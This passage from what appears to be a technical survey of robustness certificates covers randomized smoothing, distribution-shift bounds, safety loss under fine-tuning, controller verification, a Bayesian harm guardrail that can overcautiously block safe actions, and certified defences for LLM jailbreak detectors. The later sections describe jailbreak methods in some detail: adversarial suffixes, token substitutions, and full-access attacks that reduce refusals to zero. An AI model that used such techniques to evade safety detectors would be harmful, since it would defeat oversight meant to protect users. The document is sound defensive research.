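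This improvement remains valid and adds almost no computation, but it recovers only a little, and Delattre and colleagues say it does not fully explain the gap. They also found that some earlier papers divided the permitted error by two regardless of the number of labels, and they give a counterexample in which the resulting intervals are less reliable than stated. Some of the apparent tightness in those papers may therefore have come from this statistical mistake.

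### Guarantees that hold on average over inputs

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a set of 50,000 photographs would need more than 1,500 hours on the same graphics processor. In 2026, two research groups reduced this time by defining the error probability differently. In ordinary smoothing, the probability is over the random noise alone, so a certificate is reliable for each input separately. The faster methods take it over both the noise and the inputs.

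In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace the second, larger round of votes with a quick test. The test might approve an input if the classifier's top score on one noisy copy is above a threshold. They use a separate collection of typical inputs to set the threshold so that the rate of false approvals is at most 5% on average. A false approval happens when the test approves an input even though a permitted disturbance has changed the answer.

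On ImageNet, for disturbances of up to 0.14, the test approved 56% of images with one run of the network per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs. Both methods needed another 50 runs to choose the label, so the totals were 51 and 2,000. Sending the rejected images on to ordinary smoothing raised the approved share to 72% and the total to 829 runs per image.

The 5% is a share of all inputs, so if the test approves 56% of them, up to about 9% of the approved answers could be wrong in this way. The guarantee also doesn't limit how the errors are distributed, so if one class makes up 5% of the inputs, every input in that class could be a false approval. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the undisturbed inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It holds even if an attacker disturbs each input in the worst possible way, but it doesn't cover an attacker who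 chooses which inputs the system receives. Such an attacker could look for the kinds of picture on which the test fails.

Park and colleagues trained a second network to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean picture. They subtracted a safety margin, set using separate images, from each prediction and put the result into the usual formula. One run of this network replaces 10,000 noisy runs. On four image datasets, the share of images classified correctly and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under ordinary smoothing.

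In that comparison, both methods had an error probability of 25%, far above the usual 0.1%. For Park and colleagues' network, this means up to a quarter of new inputs could get a predicted vote share that is too high, and so a radius larger than the vote would justify. The guarantee also depends on the new inputs resembling the ones used to set the margin. The approach saves computation only with repeated use, because preparing the network takes as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 inputs in the ordinary way.

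These certificates give a weaker guarantee than ordinary smoothing, so the two cannot be ranked by the share of inputs they certify. The weaker guarantee may be enough for someone who cares about the overall failure rate, but defending a decision about a particular input requires a guarantee that holds for that input.

### Smoothing in high dimensions

The formula for the radius does not depend on the number of pixels, but a given Euclidean radius allows less change per pixel when the change is spread over a larger image. In a 224-by-224 colour picture, a change of size 1.0 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by less than one of the 255 brightness steps.

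A certificate needs a Euclidean radius of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ to cover every change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ values. For a limit of 8/255, that radius is 1.74 on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, and 12.2 on ImageNet. With 100,000 votes, a radius of 12.2 requires $\sigma$ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues' classifier already had only 44% ordinary accuracy at a $\sigma$ of 1.0. Its largest reported radius, 3.0, covers changes of just under 2/255 per value.

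Higher resolution does help with Euclidean radii. Suppose a picture has twice the width and height, and the classifier begins by averaging each block of four pixels. Averaging halves the noise, so $\sigma$ can be twice as large with no loss of accuracy, and the certified radius doubles. But $\sqrt{d}$ doubles too, so the certificate covers the same per-pixel limit as before. The argument also requires the extra pixels to be redundant. If each value carried separate information, averaging would destroy it along with the noise.

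A sharper proof based on the same votes cannot remove this limit. Cohen and colleagues showed that, with Gaussian noise, the set of disturbances that can be certified from the vote shares alone is exactly a Euclidean ball. A certificate for a larger per-pixel limit would need a different kind of noise or more information about the model. Different noise may not be enough. The regression paper cites a 2020 paper by Blum and colleagues titled *Random Smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images*.

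The problem is much milder when an attacker controls only a few inputs. In Li's study of network traffic, a remote attacker could directly set between 14 and 27 features, such as port numbers and packet sizes. With 14 features, a limit of 0.05 on each corresponds to a Euclidean radius of only 0.19. Adding noise to these features alone, instead of to every feature, reduced abstentions from 68% to 8% on one dataset. Much of that improvement came from training the model on the same kind of noise the certificate used. The certificate does not cover changes to any other feature, so it depends on Li having correctly identified what an attacker can control.

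## Bounds on how far safety can degrade when conditions change

The faster certificates at the end of the previous section hold only if new inputs resemble those used to prepare the certificates. In practice, conditions change when a hospital buys a different scanner, users start asking about new subjects, or a developer retrains the model. A degradation bound limits how much safety can worsen after such a change, and that limit depends heavily on how one measures the size of the change.

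### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a model fails on 1% of inputs drawn from a distribution $P$, and after deployment the inputs come from another distribution $Q$. The total-variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the model fails are one such set, so

$$Q(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{failure}) + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

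A total-variation distance of 0.2 therefore allows a failure rate of up to 21%. The rate reaches exactly 21% if a fifth of all traffic shifts from inputs the model handles correctly to inputs on which it fails.

The chi-squared distance gives a lower figure. Let $r$ be the number of times as likely an input is under $Q$ as under $P$. The chi-squared distance $\chi^2$ is the average of $(r-1)^2$ over inputs from $P$. Write $\varepsilon$ for the original failure rate and $F$ for a variable that is 1 when the model fails and 0 otherwise. Since $r$ averages 1 under $P$,

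$$Q(\text{failure}) - \varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)(F-\varepsilon)] \le \sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the average squares of its two factors. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, the right-hand side is $0.5 \times 0.0995$, or about 0.05, so the failure rate can rise from 1% to about 6%. It rises that far when every failing input becomes about six times as likely and every other input about 5% less likely.

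The two proofs are equally tight, but the second bound is lower because it permits smaller shifts. The shift that raises failures to 21% makes failing inputs 21 times as likely, which gives a chi-squared distance of about 4, above the limit of 0.25. The distance is infinite if $Q$ contains a kind of input that never occurs under $P$, so the limit also rules out new kinds of input, which may be what a developer is worried about.

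Real shifts seldom reach either bound because they don't select inputs according to whether the model fails on them. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, write the rise in the error rate as $\mathbb{E}_P[(r-1)F]$, in which only failing inputs count. A large shift among inputs that the model handles well doesn't raise the error rate, and a shift away from failing inputs lowers it. In one of their examples, a model predicts people's incomes and the data shift towards women, fewer of whom have high incomes in that dataset. The answer "low income" is then right more often, so accuracy holds steady or improves. An attacker can come much closer to the bound by finding one input on which the model fails and sending it repeatedly.

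Nguyen and colleagues' version of the total-variation bound has twice the distance on the right-hand side, which would allow 41% in the example above. The factor of two is unnecessary because only increases in probability can add failures, and increases always make up half of the total change.

Total variation can also be a poor measure of how much has changed. If a new camera makes every photograph slightly brighter, it may be that no new image is identical to an old one. The distance is then 1 and the bound is 100%, although the model may behave almost as before. The Wasserstein distance suits this case better because it is the average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) combines it with the random noise of the previous section. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and inputs move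 by 0.25 on average, accuracy on the noisy copies can fall by at most about 20 percentage points, because the copies before and after the move overlap so much.

All of these bounds require a justified limit on the size of the shift. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the total-variation bound for a detector of AI-written text, and cautions that a small sample of new documents cannot establish such a limit if the documents may come from any distribution. It also cautions that if the 1% is an average over the possible ways of calibrating the detector, the detector in use may have a higher false-alarm rate. If that rate were 3%, for example, a shift of 0.2 could raise it to 23%.

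### Estimating the damage from data

*Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares a theoretical bound with measured error under three kinds of artificial shift for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The paper's bound was much tighter than one based on the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, and the Hellinger bound applied only to small shifts. Hellinger bounds scale better, though, because they can treat the model as a black box. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) used one to obtain what it describes as the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for a full-size ImageNet classifier.

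Another approach uses unlabelled inputs from the new distribution to estimate how high the error rate could be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. For example, if the original has an error rate of 5% on old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of old inputs and 24% of new ones, disagreement rises by 20 points. The estimated limit on the new error rate is then 25%, plus an allowance for sampling. The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the original's error rate rises by no more than the critic's disagreement does.

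This makes an apparently tight bound suspect. If a poor search for a critic finds a difference of only 10 points, the limit drops to 15%, which may be below the true error rate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies this risk in the training losses researchers had used to find critics. A weak attack similarly makes a system look safer than it is.

Researchers can check these bounds by counting how often the true accuracy falls below them. *ODD* (2025) refines Rosenfeld and Garg's method to predict accuracy more closely. For both methods, the true accuracy fell below the bound less often than the permitted error probability at most of the settings tested, but for *ODD* it did so more often than permitted at a few.

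A developer who cannot limit a shift in advance can try to detect the damage instead. Nguyen and colleagues built a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data, and proved a limit on its rate of false alarms. Their proof that the monitor responds to a shift covers only extreme shifts, and it depends on a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they estimated it. The effect the monitor relies on still appeared on nine of those datasets.

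### When fine-tuning changes the model

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. Any certificate for the old weights no longer applies to the new ones, so a limit on how much safety the new weights can lose would be useful. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives such limits for two common precautions. It measures safety by the probability the model gives to the desired answers on the original safety-training data. The safety gap is the average negative logarithm of this probability, minus the lowest value that average could have.

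The first precaution is to keep the new weights within a distance $\rho$ of the old ones. If the safety gap changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in that neighbourhood, then

$$\text{new gap} \le \text{old gap} + L\rho.$$

This is a Lipschitz certificate for changes in weights instead of pixels. Like the pixel version, the bound is only as good as the value of $L$, and Chen and colleagues assume that a finite $L$ exists without calculating it.

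The second precaution is to mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, with a weight $\lambda$. The bound then has one term that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and others that grow with the difference between these examples and the original safety data. The theorem omits the constants, but the proof gives the first term as $2C/\lambda$, where $C$ bounds the absolute log-probability of every possible answer. This makes the bound vacuous for answers of ordinary length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the least likely of them must have a log-probability of −1,037 or lower. So $C$ is at least 1,037, and at $\lambda = 0.9$ the first term alone is over 2,300, whereas even a model that picked every token at random would have a gap of at most 1,037.

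The proof also assumes that fine-tuning finds the best possible weights and that the model can represent the desired answers exactly. Chen and colleagues tested the trends in their theorems on the language model Llama-2-7B, but they did not compare the size of any bound with the measured loss of alignment. Keeping the weights closer to their old values reduced that loss, as did mixing in examples more like the original ones. Their "safety" data was a general set of instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning, so the experiment measured how well the model retained its earlier training rather than whether it still refused harmful requests.

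### Why a reassuring estimate can fail

Safety seems to depend on relatively few of the billions of directions in which a model's weights can move. A random update would barely move the weights in those directions. If 100 directions out of a billion matter, they contain on average only one ten-millionth of the update's squared length. A developer can also check that the first fine-tuning step is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions and conclude that training will do little harm.

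Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that this first-order estimate can miss damage that develops as training proceeds. For example, a model might have a task weight $a$ and a safety weight $b$, both starting at zero, and be fine-tuned to reduce the loss $-a + ab$. The slope of the loss with respect to $b$ equals $a$, which is zero at the start, so the first-order estimate is that $b$ never moves. But training increases $a$ at a rate of about 1, which soon pushes $b$ downwards. After a short time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $b$ is about $-t^2/2$. If the loss of safety is $b^2/2$, it is about $t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

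Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that safety depends mainly on a few sensitive directions, that fine-tuning starts out nearly perpendicular to them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them at some minimum rate or faster. The damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time during an early period. Unlike the other theorems in this section, this one gives a lower bound on the damage. The proof doesn't give the length of the early period, and if the starting direction overlaps slightly with the sensitive ones, the bound becomes positive only after some time.

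They describe the loss of safety as inevitable, but it is inevitable only where the curvature condition holds. They could not measure that curvature in real language models because doing so requires too much computation, and their main experiments don't test the fourth-power law. They found that a few directions account for most of the sensitivity of the models they examined. They fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests. Every dataset, including those with no harmful content, made the models' answers more harmful.

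To explain the differences, Springer and colleagues scored how far each finished update lay in the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones, with one exception. When they trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA that takes less computation, they found no clear relation. The evidence therefore supports the warning against relying on the first step, but it does not yet let us predict how much a given fine-tuning run will reduce safety.

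### A thousand chances to fail

A small risk at each step can add up over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a 0.001 chance of failing at each. The chance of at least one failure depends on how the failures are related:

| Relation between failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same task | 100% |
| Independent | 63% |
| All in the same tasks | 0.1% |

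The first figure is the union bound, which adds up the chances of failure at each step and needs no assumption about how they are related. The agent reaches this bound if every task contains exactly one failure, at a random step. The second figure is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$. The third applies if one task in a thousand confuses the agent so badly that it fails at every step, while it never fails on the rest. Someone who knows only the figure of 0.001 per step cannot tell which of these is closest to the truth. The union bound is therefore the lowest bound they can justify, but it may still be 1,000 times too high for the actual agent.

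When failures are independent and the total risk is small, the union bound is only slightly higher than the true risk. For a task of 1,000 steps, each with a 0.00001 chance of failure, the bound is 1% and the true risk is 0.995%. The bound is therefore reasonable for setting a design target for each step. It is far higher than the true risk when failures tend to occur together, which is common when one misunderstanding affects everything an agent does.

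The calculation also assumes the chance is 0.001 at every step. An agent's actions change the situations it meets later, so a figure measured on typical situations may not hold after an early mistake. A proof about a whole sequence has to account for how these effects carry from one step to the next.

### Following a controller step by step

For a neural network that steers a physical system, such as a drone, a verifier can track these effects with reachability analysis. It starts with a set of possible states, finds a set that contains every command the network could give in those states, and uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state that could follow. It repeats the process from the new set. If no set of states includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

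Each enclosure is slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Consider a controller that reads a position $x$ and orders a move of $-x/2$. The position halves at every step, so after ten steps a starting range of −1 to 1 has shrunk to about −0.001 to 0.001. A verifier that keeps only ranges adds a position between −1 and 1 to a move between −0.5 and 0.5 and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5. It ignores the fact that the move depends on the position, just as interval bounds ignore the dependence between two units in a network. After ten steps its range is about −58 to 58, so a very stable system appears unstable.

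Better tools keep much of this link by describing later states as functions of the starting state, but some error remains and accumulates. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) left one established tool out of its accuracy comparison because that tool's results loosened so quickly as the number of control steps grew. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) attributes the failures of two other tools in simulated maze tests to the same kind of error.

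An annual competition shows what current tools can prove. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives results for five tools on 12 benchmark systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) repeats the tests for four of those tools, using the same benchmarks and hardware. The four tools proved, disproved and left unresolved essentially the same cases as in 2025. The table gives the 2026 results of three tools on the cases that best show the effect of over-approximation.

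| System | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with four rotors | proved, 33 seconds | proved, 58 minutes | only for starting ranges 1% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | unresolved | no result listed | only for half the range of starting speeds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | only for starting ranges 40% as wide | unresolved | no result listed |
| Robot, ordinary training | proved, 412 seconds | proved, 135 seconds | unresolved |
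| Robot, robust training | proved, 2 seconds | proved, 22 seconds | proved, 8 seconds |

The drone's controller is the same in every column, and CORA proved that it meets its specification from the full starting range. JuliaReach's range is therefore much smaller because its analysis is looser. CROWN-Reach obtained a proof by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces and analysing each separately, a version of the branch-and-bound method described earlier.

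No tool has settled the docking problem. Simulated flights look stable but cover only some starting points, and CORA's enclosure grows uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, so the true answer remains unknown. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, under which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. For the pole, they suspect the frequency of control. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds requires 500 rounds of enclosure.

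The robot's two controllers show that training can reduce this loss of precision. The developers trained one of them on sets of nearby states instead of single states, and CORA needed about 2 seconds for that controller, compared with 412 for the other. All the controllers in the competition are small, with at most a thousand neurons.

*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) cites older proofs that some questions about neural networks running for an unlimited time are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. For a particular system, a verifier can sometimes avoid the accumulation by finding an inductive invariant, a set of safe states that the system cannot leave in one step. Such a set is difficult to find, but once the verifier has one, checking a single step covers any number of steps.

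### A cautious bound from a Bayesian predictor

Reachability analysis needs the equations of the system, and nobody has those for an agent that acts in the wider world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) considers a predictor that keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updates the weight of each (its posterior probability) as data arrive. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the chance of harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

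Averaging over the hypotheses can hide a serious risk. Suppose the predictor has three:

| Hypothesis | Weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.6%, but if C is true, the real chance is 40%. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis that remains plausible, which here is 40%. A guardrail with a 5% limit would then block an action that the average would have allowed.

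The method needs a cutoff for "plausible" that is unlikely to exclude the true hypothesis. Data generated by the true hypothesis can occasionally make it look improbable, but a theorem guarantees that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, its weight never falls below $\delta$ times its starting weight, however long the predictor keeps learning. This holds because the starting weight divided by the current weight averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so the ratio rarely becomes very large. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of 10% and $\delta$ is 5%, keeping every hypothesis with a weight of at least 0.5% retains the true one with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever the true hypothesis is retained, the highest chance of harm under any retained hypothesis is a valid upper bound.

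The bound can be very loose. If A is true, 40% is 400 times the real chance of harm. More data reduces the weight of C only if C makes different predictions about what the predictor observes. Two hypotheses that agree about everything seen so far but disagree about an untried action keep their relative weights, so the guardrail remains most cautious where the data can't distinguish between hypotheses.

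Bengio and colleagues examined this problem in a small simulation. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options with uncertain payoffs, and a payoff that was too high caused an "explosion" that counted as harm. With a low plausibility cutoff, the guardrail considered more alarming hypotheses, so it overestimated the risk and blocked actions that were safe enough, which reduced the agent's reward. A higher cutoff made the guardrail less overcautious but weakened the guarantee, because it was more likely to exclude the true hypothesis.

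The theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, that the predictor calculates the weights exactly, and that someone has defined harm correctly. Choosing the cutoff also requires knowing how much weight the true hypothesis had at the start. A neural network that approximates the weights would add errors that the proof does not cover. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose building a predictor of this kind, called Scientist AI, partly as a guardrail for other systems. Their proposal is a research plan, and the bound's overcaution remains an unsolved problem.

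### Error on unseen data

Generalisation bounds put an upper limit on a model's error rate on new inputs from the same distribution as its training data. They make no assumption about what that distribution is, and for a long time they were vacuous for neural networks.

A simple bound shows why. If a network takes up $k$ bits of storage, there are at most $2^k$ possible networks. Training may pick any of them, so the proof applies a union bound to them all. With 95% probability over the choice of $n$ training examples,

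$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}.$$

For a network with a million 32-bit weights and 50,000 examples, the square-root term in the bound is about 15. This limits the error to 1,500%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If the same network could be compressed to 20,000 bits, the term would be 0.37. Researchers made progress by compressing networks, or by adding random noise to the weights and certifying the noisy network, which takes less information to describe.

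In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collect earlier results and add their own. A selection appears below. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Year | What the bound covers | Test set | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | network with noisy weights | MNIST | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| 2019 | compressed network | MNIST | about 1% | about 46% |
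| 2021 | network with noisy weights | MNIST | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| 2022 | compressed network | CIFAR-10 | not listed | about 58.2% |
| 2026 | ordinary network, through a substitute | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| 2026 | ordinary network | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| 2026 | ordinary network | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The last two rows show Göring and colleagues' own bound. They train one network on all the data and another on four fifths of it. For each image in the remaining fifth, they use the second network's last hidden layer to find the most similar training images, and take the most common label among them. The bound adds up how often this label is wrong, how often it differs from the second network's answer, and how often the two networks disagree. On CIFAR-10 these rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the rest of the 12.4% bound mainly allows for sampling error.

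The sum is loose partly because the three kinds of event overlap or cancel. An unusual image may cause all three at once, and the second network may be right where the similar images are wrong. On CIFAR-100, the same method gave a bound of 99.3% for a small image transformer whose measured error was 37.1%. That bound is higher than the 99% error expected from guessing at random among the 100 classes.

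Relying on similar images also makes the bound looser than necessary. The held-out fifth has labels, so one could count the second network's errors on it directly. An ordinary test gives an even tighter bound. An error rate of 4.3% on 10,000 test images gives an upper limit of about 4.7% with 95% confidence, provided nobody used those images to make choices about the model. Göring and colleagues' three terms are more useful for finding out why a network fails on new data. When the team trained networks to push images of the same class apart internally, training accuracy stayed near 100% but accuracy on new images collapsed, and the first term revealed the problem.

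Every bound in the table covers average error on the same distribution. None covers the worst case around an input, or every possible input as the compact proofs for small transformers do. Göring and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same classes as ImageNet, and present the result as an extension to distribution shift. For the best model, the bound on ImageNet-V2 was 43.0% and the measured error was 37.5%. On ImageNet itself, the bound was 23.1% and the measured error was 20.9%.

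The number of images explains nearly all of the wider gap on ImageNet-V2, which the paper attributes to the harder setting. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 photographs, which leaves 2,000 for evaluation after the paper's split, and the formula gives a gap of about 5.5 points for that many photographs at this error rate. The method also needs labelled photographs from the new collection, so it measures performance after a shift and cannot bound the decline beforehand. Without such labels, one has to add a bound on the effect of the shift to the certified limit. For the CIFAR-10 network, a total-variation distance of 0.2 would raise that limit from 12.4% to 32.4%.

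## Certificates for language models

Certificates for language models count changes to a prompt, because words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can. They prove that a verdict stays the same when an attacker changes at most $k$ tokens or adds a suffix of limited length. The verdict usually comes from a safety detector, a model that labels a prompt harmful or safe before the main model answers it. The certificates are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that attackers alter so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse.

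### Erase-and-check

An attacker can hide a harmful request from a detector by adding meaningless tokens to the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check. It runs the detector on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. It labels the prompt harmful if the detector flags any of these versions. If the attacker added at most $d$ tokens, one version is exactly the original request, so the method catches every request that the detector catches in its original form.

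The certified accuracy is therefore at least the detector's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which researchers can measure without running an attack. That accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful requests with the language model Llama 2 as the detector, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task. These figures hold for any $d$, but a larger $d$ gives the detector more chances to wrongly flag a safe prompt. At $d = 20$, about 97% of safe prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

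The number of texts to check grows quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. For a prompt of 30 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20, it is:

| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 411 |
| Scattered | about 1.05 billion |

Even with DistilBERT and short prompts, checking for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. In the suffix setting, Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only a random 30% of the texts. This caught more than 90% of the prompts produced by one attack, but it gives no guarantee.

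One flagged text is enough because the method guards only against harmful prompts being labelled safe. Kumar and colleagues reason that attackers want this error and have little to gain from making safe prompts look harmful. This is less true of an attacker who can insert text into someone else's prompt to get it blocked. If the method instead took a majority vote among the shortened texts, it could certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens.

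### Masking and replacing tokens

Unlike erase-and-check, smoothing covers changes to the words of the request itself, because random noise can hide any token. Chen and colleagues make many noisy copies of a prompt by masking each token with probability $\beta$. A second model fills in the masked tokens, and the detector then labels each restored copy. The certificate concerns the share of copies that the detector labels harmful.

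Suppose an attacker changes $d$ tokens. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, masks cover all the changed positions, so the copies look the same as they would have without the attack. The attacker may influence all the others. If the detector flags a share $p$ of the copies of the original prompt, it must therefore flag at least

$$p - (1 - \beta^d)$$

of the copies of the altered one.

Chen and colleagues derive this bound by solving a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by weight and value. Each item is a possible noisy copy, its weight is its probability under the original prompt, and its value is its probability under the altered prompt. As in the argument for images, the worst possible detector flags the copies with the least value per unit of weight, up to a total weight of $p$. The same calculation works for noise that replaces tokens with random ones, and it gives almost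 the same bound when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Again, nobody can prove a better bound from $p$ alone.

The bound falls quickly. With $\beta = 0.1$, even a detector that flags every copy of the original is only guaranteed to flag 10% after one change and 1% after two. A majority vote could never certify even one changed token, so Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0046%, which raises an alarm if more than about one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. They chose this figure because finding no harmful-looking copies among 100,000 noisy copies of a safe prompt gives 99% confidence that the true share is no higher. But they set the threshold on the same safe prompts they used to check it, so the false-alarm rate on other prompts is unknown.

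With this threshold and a million copies of each prompt, a detector built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 token changes on 50 harmful requests. The radius depends heavily on the threshold. In a comparison of three detectors with masking, raising the threshold to 1% reduced the average radius from 1.64 to 0.89, and raising it to 10% reduced the radius to zero.

The threshold also caps the radius. For $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta^4$ is 0.01%, which is above the threshold, and $\beta^5$ is 0.001%, which is below it, so no prompt can have a radius above four with masking, however harmful it is. For $\beta = 0.25$, the cap is seven. Chen and colleagues used $\beta = 0.25$ in their suffix setting, where a Llama-3-8B detector had an average radius of 6.57 with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. Both averages are so close to the cap that they reflect the settings more than the detector's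 quality.

The radius of 6.41 is the number of tokens that an attacker may replace in the region where the defence applies noise, not the length of a suffix. In this setting, the defence leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt unchanged, adds 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and applies noise to everything after the tenth token. Setting $\beta$ to 1 makes the radius infinite, because the text after the tenth token then has no effect on the detector.

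Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to certify a majority vote instead. They never mask the application's fixed template, and they fine-tune the model to cope with missing words. In tests, this reduced the success rate of one family of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. But their certification algorithm is too lenient, because it certifies a change if the winning verdict's lead is above $1 - 2P$ rather than the correct limit of $2 - 2P$, where $P$ is the chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens.

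Suppose one changed token appears in half of the copies, and 75% of the original copies lead to a refusal. The printed condition certifies the refusal because its lead of 50 points is above zero. But the changed token could reverse the verdict in every copy that contains it, leaving refusals in as few as 25% of the copies. Under the correct condition, certifying a refusal against even one change requires hiding more than half of the words that an attacker can alter.

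### When changed words change the meaning

For text, a larger radius is not always better. Replacing "steal" with "wash" makes "How do I steal a car?" harmless, so a detector that kept its verdict under every one-word change would be wrong about one of the two questions. If removing $K$ tokens is enough to make a request harmless, a detector that is always correct can keep its verdict for at most $K - 1$ changes. Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound.

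They estimated $K$ themselves for each of the 50 requests, and $K - 1$ averaged 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's certified radius of 2.02 is therefore close to the largest radius one should want for these requests, although another annotator might count the essential words differently.

The average radius of one of their certificates rose to 2.76, past the limit, when GPT-4o restored the masked words before a Llama-3-8B detector classified the text. The proof is still valid, because GPT-4o can fill in a harmful request from the remaining words even after someone has changed the essential ones. But the researchers report that some of these certificates guarantee an alarm on harmless prompts. The digit classifier of Tramèr and colleagues had the same fault, because its certified label stayed the same on images that people read as a different digit.

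Suffixes raise the same problem. If the detector flags a harmful request on its own, erase-and-check must also flag that request when it is followed by an instruction not to answer it, even though the combined prompt is arguably harmless.

With longer prompts, the certificates fall far below the Human Bound. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, they put the Human Bound at 14.60, since a harmless version would need changes in every repetition. Masking certified a radius of only 3.88 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.84 for $\beta = 0.25$, again just below the ceilings of four and seven.

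### Attack results that look too good

Test results can mislead more than these certificates, even though the certified radii are so small. Chen and colleagues tested four defences that use no randomness, including filters for odd-looking text and added safety instructions. When they prepared their strongest attack without access to the defence, Llama-3-8B refused 98% to 100% of 50 harmful requests. When the attack had full access to the defended system, the model refused none. Across three models and the same four defences, the refusal rate under the full-access attack was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the other.

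The full attack left refusal rates of 62% to 88% against defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the prompt. The researchers suspect that the randomness hides failures, and they give an example that the attack missed. Their detector with random masking labels a harmful request safe when an instruction not to answer follows it, and that instruction fits easily within the 20 tokens the attack could add. This proves that added text can change the label, but a model that obeyed the instruction would not give a harmful answer. The true worst-case refusal rate is probably much lower than 62% to 88%, but the example does not show how much lower it is for failures that lead to harmful answers.

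The certificates cannot settle the question either. They cover a detector's verdict when about six or seven tokens are replaced. The attacks added 20 tokens, and the researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases in the full system's responses. The certificates and attacks therefore do not give lower and upper bounds on the same quantity, whereas they can for an image classifier.

### SmoothLLM and the fragility of attacks

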